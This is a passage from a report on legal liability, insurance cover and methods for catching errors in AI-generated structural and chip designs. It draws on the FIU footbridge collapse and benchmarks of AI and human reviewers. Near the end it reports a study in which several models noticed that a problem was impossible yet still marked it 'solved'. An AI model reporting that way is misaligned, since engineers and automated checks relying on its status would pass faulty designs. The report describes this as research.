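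Under the decision, the engineering firm could bear most of the loss. If it pays the visitor $1 million and the agent costs $12,000 a year, a cap at one year's fee would limit its recovery to 1.2 percent of the loss. The firm would also face the objection that it ignored warnings, as Mortenson did. It could negotiate a higher cap before buying, but a small firm has little bargaining power.

The cap does not bind the visitor, who never accepted the licence. Timberline's terms were written to cover claims "by any other party", but a contract cannot normally take away the rights of someone who did not agree to it. The visitor can therefore sue the vendor directly for negligence or argue that the agent was a defective product.

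### When software is a product in US law

Under strict product liability, a seller can be liable for an injury from a defective product even if the seller took all reasonable care. This rule does not apply to professional services, so claims against an engineer generally require proof of negligence. Whether software is a product depends on state law and is still unsettled. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law defines products mainly as tangible goods, but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

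Several courts have treated printed aeronautical charts as products after pilots relied on faulty ones and crashed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a book about mushrooms as a product, although two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants. The court said a chart is like a compass, whereas the claim about the book concerned its ideas. It also remarked that software that fails to produce its intended result might count as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character Technologies chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

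A structural design agent is more like the chart than the mushroom book, because its users rely on it for technical results. A tool that a vendor builds to order for one firm looks more like a service than a product. Even if the court treats the agent as a product, one wrong calculation may not prove a defect. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The visitor could propose the simple comparison of load factors as that alternative, which would cost the vendor very little to add.

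The vendor would answer that it sold the agent to professionals whose job was to check its work, so the engineer's failure to check it was the real cause. That is a serious argument if the tool only drafts calculations, but a less persuasive one if the vendor advertised ready-to-build designs.

People injured when a generated chip fails have an easier claim. A brake controller is plainly a product, so an injured driver can sue the carmaker, and often the chip firm, without proving that anyone was careless. The driver's claim is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the RTL code.

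### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, will soon expressly treat software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. It counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers and exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

The visitor must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The directive makes the proof easier in two ways:

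- **Disclosure.** If the visitor presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, such as records of how often the agent has omitted load factors. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, adds that courts can require the evidence in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
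- **Presumptions.** The court presumes a defect if the vendor refuses to disclose evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) describes a further presumption for claimants who face excessive technical difficulties but show that a defect or causal link is likely.

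The vendor can rebut any of these. In the beam case, the calculation would probably be good evidence of a defect. A court could then presume that the defect caused the sagging, and the vendor would have to show that the boxes would have overloaded even a correct beam. The engineer's mistake would not reduce what the vendor owes the visitor, although the vendor could claim a contribution from the engineer. The vendor cannot exclude or cap this liability in a licence.

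The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. Only individuals can claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Mortenson could not have used the directive to recover its $1.95 million.

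An engineer's design is a service, and the directive does not apply to services as such. The building is not a product either, because products must be movable. The steel beam is a product, even after the builder installs it, but the steel has no defect. The visitor would therefore sue the engineer under ordinary national law and the vendor under the directive.

Some generated designs are products themselves. According to BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, the German bill counts computer files for 3D printing and templates for drilling, turning and milling machines as products, but not the bare source code of software. A firm that sells a print file for a generated bracket could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, while one that sends a drawing of the same bracket provides a service.

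Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT remains liable for mistakes under the existing rules but does not become a manufacturer. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who uses an agent internally. An engineering firm that developed its own agent and sold it to other firms would be a manufacturer.

### Which countries are ready

The new rules cover any product that first reaches the market, or goes into use, after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This is likely to matter for agents, since vendors often replace the underlying model.

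The directive takes effect through national laws, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, so at least four countries have finished. Public consultation on Austria's draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

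A directive does not bind private companies directly, so in a country that misses the deadline, the visitor would have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. National laws may also differ. The directive generally forbids stricter or weaker rules, but Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the presumption based on technical difficulty.

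The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to help people who have to prove fault, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed an EU lawmaker who wants new legislation to fill the gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the centrist parties disagree about it. The old proposal would probably not have helped in a claim against the engineer, because its preamble excluded cases in which a person makes the decision after considering an AI system's advice.

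### What an engineer's insurance covers

An insurer usually pays for a design error, because design firms rarely keep enough cash for a large claim. The firm's professional liability insurance covers negligence in professional services and the cost of defending a claim, even a groundless one.

According to Erger's column, a firm's insurance policy won't pay for breaking a promise of a perfect design unless the firm was also negligent. The policy probably wouldn't cover a guarantee that an agent's output is free of errors either. It also doesn't pay for damage that other people caused. Some contracts make the engineer pay for all damage caused "in whole or in part" by the engineer's negligence. If the engineer was only 55 percent to blame, the firm must pay the other 45 percent itself.

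Suppose a jury awards the visitor $2 million and assigns 70 percent of the blame to the firm, which therefore owes $1.4 million. The firm has a $1 million policy and, as in many such policies, defence costs count towards the limit. If the defence costs $200,000, the insurer has $800,000 left for the visitor and the firm must pay the other $600,000 itself. If the firm had also agreed to cover the owner's and tenant's shares, it would have to pay $1.2 million.

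### Exclusions for generative AI

Verisk, whose ISO division writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 that insurers can choose to add to their policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, describes them.

| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI | Possible effect on the beam claim |
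|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury under a general liability policy | Could leave the builder or owner without cover |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation | None |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under a policy for products and completed work | Could affect a builder or a maker of generated parts |

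General liability insurance covers accidents such as a visitor tripping over a cable. Insurers usually exclude professional services from an engineering firm's general policy, so CG 40 47 hardly changes the engineer's coverage for a design error, but it could matter much more to a builder. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the insurance broker Gallagher, gives the example of an AI-assisted shop drawing or calculation that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse to pay even if the builder's staff had reviewed and approved it.

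The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A diffusion model that proposes a bracket probably meets this definition, but a conventional topology optimizer that produces the same bracket probably does not, because it is not trained on data. After an accident, the insurer and the builder could disagree about which program was used to design the part, so there is good reason to keep records of the tools.

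*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports that some insurers now exclude any use of AI from cover for company directors and employment claims, and that some are declining to cover AI errors under technology and professional policies. It warns that changes made through definitions or application questions may be hard to notice. Big "I" quotes one insurer's exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". In an engineer's professional policy, that wording could exclude the beam claim entirely.

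In the 2025 edition of an annual survey by three American professional and trade bodies, nearly all of the engineers' insurers called the professional liability insurance market stable, competitive and favourable to buyers, according to NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025). Most said that their underwriters did not yet use AI as a criterion when deciding whom to insure and at what price, though they were starting to ask firms how they supervise AI-assisted work.

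The two accounts are compatible, because the standard exclusions are for general liability and the survey concerns professional liability. The survey also predates the January forms. Brokers and law firms have a commercial reason to stress gaps in cover, since they sell advice on closing them, and insurers have as much reason to describe their market as healthy. For an engineering firm, the survey is better evidence of what its insurer was doing in 2025, but the reported exclusions are a reason to read the next renewal carefully.

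The calm is also weak evidence of how generated designs will perform. The insurers reported that complex claims can now take three to five years to resolve, up from 18 months, so most of the claims they have paid probably concern designs made before engineers used agents. They also said that insufficient oversight, often of less experienced staff, was a common cause of losses that reach the policy limit. Engineers who supervise agents too loosely could cause the same kind of loss.

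New policies are appearing for firms that lose cover. Big “I” describes one from the start-up Testudo that covers injuries and property damage from relying on AI output. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately, but he would benefit if they did.

Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the engineer did the work. If an engineer seals the beam design in 2026 and the visitor sues in 2029, the claim falls under the 2029 policy, which may contain an AI exclusion that did not exist when the engineer chose to use the agent.

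## Finding errors that look right

Lawsuits and insurance deal with a faulty design after it has caused harm. Finding the fault before construction or manufacture costs far less, but it is difficult. By then engineers have usually rejected the designs that look wrong, so the remaining faults are in designs that have passed every check so far.

### What hides a fault

It helps to sort these faults by what hides them, because each kind calls for a different test.

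| What hides the fault | Example in a structure | Example in a circuit | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong input | The analysis uses an office floor load for a room that will store files | The circuit reads the two halves of a sensor value in the wrong order | Take the inputs from the brief again and compare them |
| A demand left out | The analysis covers gravity but not wind | Nobody considered two requests arriving at once | List the demands without looking at the design, then search for the worst one |
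| A check never run | Every beam passes, but nobody checked the connections | The logic passes simulation, but nobody checked for signals that arrive too early | Compare the list of required checks with the records of those that ran |
| An error shared by generator and checker | The reviewer reruns the designer's own file, which lacks the weight of the floors | One language model misreads the specification and writes both the circuit and its tests | Build a separate model from the brief |
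| A fault outside the tested conditions | A footbridge carries a still load safely but shakes when people walk on it | A memory works at the only address the test uses | Change the conditions and test again |

Real failures fit these rows fairly well, though some belong in more than one. The design of a temporary road bridge at Miamitown, Ohio, left out sideways loads, and in 1989 floating debris in a swollen river brought down part of the bridge. Testing did not cover the conditions that triggered Intel's division fault. At Sleipner A, the software that chose which places to check used the same wrong forces as the design. Running the same check again would not have exposed any of these faults.

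### Hand checks and separate models

An order-of-magnitude check is a calculation short enough to do on paper. Suppose an agent designs a six-storey office frame with columns on an 8 by 6 metre grid. An inner column supports 48 square metres of each floor. With a dead load of 5 kN per square metre and a live load of 2.5, the factored load is 10 kN per square metre, so the column carries about 48 × 6 × 10 = 2,880 kN at its base. Codes allow a lower live load for a column that supports many floors, which could reduce the total to about 2,200 kN. If the agent's report gives 1,440 kN, the analysis is missing some of the load, because the factored dead load alone is 1,728 kN.

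The same approach works for chips. High-definition video at 60 frames per second contains 1,920 × 1,080 × 60, or about 124 million, pixels per second. A circuit that handles one pixel per clock cycle at 100 million cycles per second can't keep up, even if it processes every test image correctly.

Hand checks find large errors. To find smaller ones, a second engineer can build a separate model, which should use the spans, loads and materials from the brief and the drawings, not from the generated analysis file. For a circuit, an engineer who has not seen the RTL code can write a simple reference program from the specification and compare its outputs with the circuit's.

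When two models agree, that is evidence only about the parts they do not share. When preparing the mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) solved each one with two different numerical methods and required the results to agree to one part in a million. This practically rules out a slip in the calculation. But both methods solved the same equations, so their agreement could not show that those equations were the right ones. For three of the five main types of problem, Yang and Wang therefore added a check with a separate engineering program.

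### Searching for the worst case

A smaller load can be worse for a structure than a larger one. If a beam runs over three supports in two equal spans, putting live load on only one span makes the peak bending near the middle of that span about 36 percent greater than loading both, because load on the neighbouring span partly counteracts the bending. An analysis that loads every span therefore looks severe but misses the worst case for bending within a span. A beam with ten spans has 1,024 possible arrangements of loaded and empty spans, and a computer can try them all.

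Circuits have too many possible inputs to test them all, so engineers direct tests at the conditions most likely to expose faults. Suppose a chip has a 64-slot buffer that stores data until the next circuit is ready, and a fault makes it lose data if a new item arrives when it is full. In a random test, an item might arrive in a quarter of the clock cycles while the receiver is ready in half of them. The buffer would then be full in roughly one cycle in 10³⁰, so the test would almost certainly never find the fault. An engineer can find it in seconds by stopping the receiver until the buffer fills and another item arrives.

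A related method is to change one assumption at a time and see whether the pass or fail result changes. The steel floor beam from the AISC example has a utilization ratio of 0.70 with bracing from the floor and 2.8 without it. Because the result depends so heavily on the bracing, the engineer knows to inspect it on site. Changes in operating conditions also exposed most of the new failures in the AIChipBench circuits.

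### Planting known faults

Engineers can measure how good a design's checks are by planting faults in it on purpose. In chip design this is called mutation testing. A program makes many copies of a circuit, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. The testbench "kills" an altered copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails. The kill rate is the share of mutants killed.

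*GateTruth* (2026) applied mutation testing to the testbenches of RTLLM, an older public collection of circuit problems. The testbenches killed 440 of 775 mutants, or 56.8 percent. For three designs, including an 8-bit adder, they killed none, so a model can get full marks on such a problem with a faulty circuit. The median design had a kill rate of 74.0 percent, but some designs with many mutants had much lower rates, so a single average can be misleading.

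Adding more tests does not necessarily help. One testbench in *VeriBugBench* (2026) wrote to and read from address zero of a memory 100 times, so it could not detect a fault at any other address. *VeriBugBench* added tests written by a language model, including some at other addresses, but the average kill rate across all its projects rose only from 36.0 to 39.5 percent.

A low kill rate does not always mean the tests are weak, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing a delay that only a simulator uses has no effect on the finished chip. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) used surviving mutants to improve a set of formal assertions, and the final assertions killed at least 90 percent of the mutants in six of seven designs. In the seventh, a memory controller, they killed only 36.8 percent. Some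 of its mutants changed the timing in ways that had no visible effect within the limited number of clock cycles the proof covered.

Planting harmless changes is also useful, because a check that rejects everything would catch every fault. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that scores computer drawings of bridges and tunnels against the originals, by altering each of 232 correct drawings in ten ways. Moving a whole page by 3 millimetres, which does not matter, left the average score at 98.6 out of 100. Moving the reinforcing bars onto the layer for outlines reduced it much more. The printed page looked the same, so a reviewer who sees only the print cannot find this error, but anyone who hides the outlines in the file would hide the reinforcement too.

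An engineering firm could test its own reviews the same way, by planting errors in calculations. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewer finds 14 of them along with 7 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 70 percent of them, so the calculations had about 10 real errors and about 3 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 86 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, so a realistic test would delete a whole load case or a connection check as well as change numbers.

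### What a second check is worth

Suppose a firm has 1,000 generated designs, of which 50 are faulty, and two checks that each catch 90 percent of faults. The first check misses 5 faulty designs. If the checks are independent, the second catches 90 percent of those, leaving an average of 0.5 undetected.

Now suppose that both checks use the analysis file that the design agent wrote, and that the errors in 3 of those 5 designs are in that file. Neither check can detect them. The second check still catches 90 percent of the other 2, so 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 faulty designs escape, more than six times as many. The firm could add a third check:

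| Third check | Faulty designs that escape, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| Catches 90 percent of the faults it can detect, but uses the same file | 3.02 |
| Catches only half of all faults, but starts from the brief | 1.6 |
| Catches 90 percent of all faults and starts from the brief | 0.32 |

A crude hand check is more useful here than another sophisticated program that would miss the same errors. A second language model may not add much independence either, since the stronger model used as a judge in the Vibe Building experiment was hardly more reliable than the model that proposed the designs.

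Firms can plant faults in designs to measure how often two checks miss the same ones. If each check misses 10 percent of 200 planted faults and the misses are independent, about 2 faults should get past both. If 10 get past both, the checks tend to miss the same faults.

### The Florida International University footbridge

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a road that was partly open to traffic. One worker and five people in vehicles died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) attributes the collapse to errors in the calculated load and capacity of one joint, and to a peer review that missed them.

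The bridge was a 174-foot (53-metre) concrete truss with a single row of sloping and vertical members connecting the walkway to a canopy. At the north end, a sloping member pushed outwards against the walkway, and a joint had to stop it from sliding off. If the joint failed, nothing else could carry the load.

The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, made four computer models of the bridge at different stages. The model of the completed bridge gave a sliding force of about 2,000 kips at this joint (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). Two other models gave less than 1,000, and the designers used those. NTSB could not determine why they ignored the larger figure. Four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration later modelled the bridge as it stood on the day it collapsed, each using different software, and got between 1,806 and 1,846 kips.

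The designers also overestimated the joint's capacity. Part of its resistance was friction, which increases with the weight pressing down on the joint. Under bridge codes, designers multiply weight by 1.25 when it is a load the structure must carry. Here the weight increased the joint's resistance, so the designers should have used no more than its actual value, and preferably 90 percent of it. Instead, they multiplied it by 1.25 and counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there. Their estimate of the joint's capacity was about 20 percent higher than the Highway Administration's.

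The calculated demand was 46 percent too low, so the two errors together made the utilization ratio appear to be less than half its real value. A joint with a true ratio of 2 would have appeared to pass at 0.9. The design had 4.8 square inches of reinforcing steel across the joint, but it needed about 13 square inches more by a corrected calculation.

Florida required an independent peer review because the bridge type was unusual. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices, but the state insisted on a separate firm. Louis Berger offered to do the review in ten weeks for $110,000, then agreed to do the same work in seven weeks for $61,000 after FIGG received lower bids. Its engineer used different software from the designers but modelled only the finished bridge, and did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the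 joints, but that the designers had not agreed to the time and budget for it. Louis Berger nevertheless certified that the plans met the requirements. The firm was not qualified to review complex concrete bridges, though the state had mistakenly listed it as qualified on its website.

This review was independent in the usual sense, with a separate firm, engineer and program, but it failed because nobody checked the part that was wrong. The NTSB concluded that requiring reviewers to check every joint might have prevented the collapse. A reviewer of a generated design should therefore list which joints, load cases and construction stages they checked and which they did not. The designers' own models also differed by a factor of two, and someone should have found out why before choosing either figure.

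Like the sagging roof in Hartford, the bridge showed signs of failure before it collapsed. Cracks appeared at the joint three weeks earlier, when workers removed the temporary supports, and grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers usually accept. FIGG decided, without an independent review, to retighten the steel rods in the sloping member. Because of the member's angle, tightening the rods added about 1.6 times as much sliding force as clamping force. The bridge fell during this work. This account rests mainly on the federal investigation, since ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a later commentary by a committee of forensic engineers, did not include a separate investigation.

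### How well AI reviewers find errors

AI reviewers are improving quickly, but their results depend heavily on the type of error. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik et al., 2026) gave agents real construction documents, many with planted defects. In one task, the agents had to find notes that did not match the part of the drawing they pointed to. They scored 100 percent when the text alone revealed the mismatch, though this covers only two drawings, and averaged 5 percent when they had to follow the line from the note to the part. The best score for reviewing suppliers' documents against the specifications and drawings was 23 out of 100, and the agents tended to report problems that did not exist.

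Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones read drawings much better. In November, Zheng and colleagues found that the best of seven models correctly answered more than 93 percent of expert-reviewed questions about civil engineering drawings, although the questions did not involve planted defects. When the models had to adapt a drawing to new dimensions, the best one got only 48 percent of the changed values right. Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's skill at reading drawings poorly predicted its skill at producing them.

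Yang and Wang tested whether models notice when a calculation makes no sense. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, changing one fact in the second version of each to make it impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on ground that can push up but not pull down, and the loads must lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that this end has moved down by 2.84 millimetres. The models had to report each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and were not warned that some were impossible. The table shows results for five of the 14 models in the first round of tests, including results on a separate set of 25 valid problems.

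| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

How well a model solved valid problems only roughly predicted how well it rejected impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved more valid problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected a quarter as many impossible ones.

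Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected version and still reported the original as "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would probably notice, but a program that reads only the status would pass the design on. In five of the replies, the correction appeared only in the prose.

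Yang and Wang tried to fix this by replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and the reason. In a second round of tests, this raised the number of impossible problems that Opus 5 rejected from 12 to 30, and the number that Opus 4.8 rejected from 9 to 30. But Opus 4.8 then solved only 19 of the 30 valid versions, down from 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29. Results also varied between rounds. With the original prompt, Opus 5 rejected 12 impossible problems in this round but between 23 and 29 in three earlier runs. A firm that relies on a model as a reviewer would need to retest it regularly on both sound and faulty designs.

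The percentages may not apply to an agent with a solver, because the models could not use engineering software and eight of the 12 missed rejections involved the beam with the contradictory gauge. RTLReviewBench found that language models reviewing circuit code tend to make the opposite mistake and reject correct designs.

### How well people find errors

No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors practising structural or chip engineers find in AI-generated designs. The evidence on how they check AI output is mostly self-reported. In Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), a survey by a maker of online calculators, 89 percent of engineers said they verify every AI result, and 52 percent said they use quick hand calculations. People tend to overstate their diligence, and the survey did not test whether the checks find errors.

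Engineering students report less thorough checking. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), about a quarter of students said they verify an AI answer by solving the problem again, and about a third said they follow the AI's steps. Following the steps is unlikely to reveal a missing load, because every step after the omission can be correct.

Controlled experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, come from other professions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced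 radiologists rated 79.7 and 19.8 percent correctly. Experience greatly reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another, in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This effort matters for engineers because checking a generated frame may take 20 hours, while accepting it takes one signature.

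Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and all four studies without bias also used experts on suitable tasks. Engineers who risk their licences may therefore do better than the online participants. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so engineers may not be immune.

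The way people check may matter more than how carefully they do it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional data analysts who checked analyses by an AI. They began by looking at what the AI had done, and asked whether the result made sense only when something looked off. If an error looks right, they might never ask that question. An engineer can avoid this by estimating the column load before opening the agent's report.

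*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence from experiments in other fields that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. It also distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the tool did not report. Deciding first probably helps with both, but to avoid omissions the engineer also needs their own list of what to check.

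This depends on engineers keeping the skill to make such estimates. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting abnormalities* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that doctors who examined patients' bowels with AI help found fewer abnormalities once the help was gone. Prevatt, a structural engineer, raises a similar concern in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (2026) about a profession that increasingly treats its work as a set of separate tasks to automate. Nobody seems to have measured a similar loss of skill among structural engineers.

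An experiment on engineers would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant errors of all five kinds in generated calculations and circuit code, then ask some engineers to write down their own estimates before seeing the AI's report and others to start with the report. One suitable measure, described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, is how often a wrong suggestion overturns an initially correct judgment. The experiment should also record how long each review takes, because the engineer who reviewed the Florida footbridge blamed a lack of time and budget for not analysing the joints.
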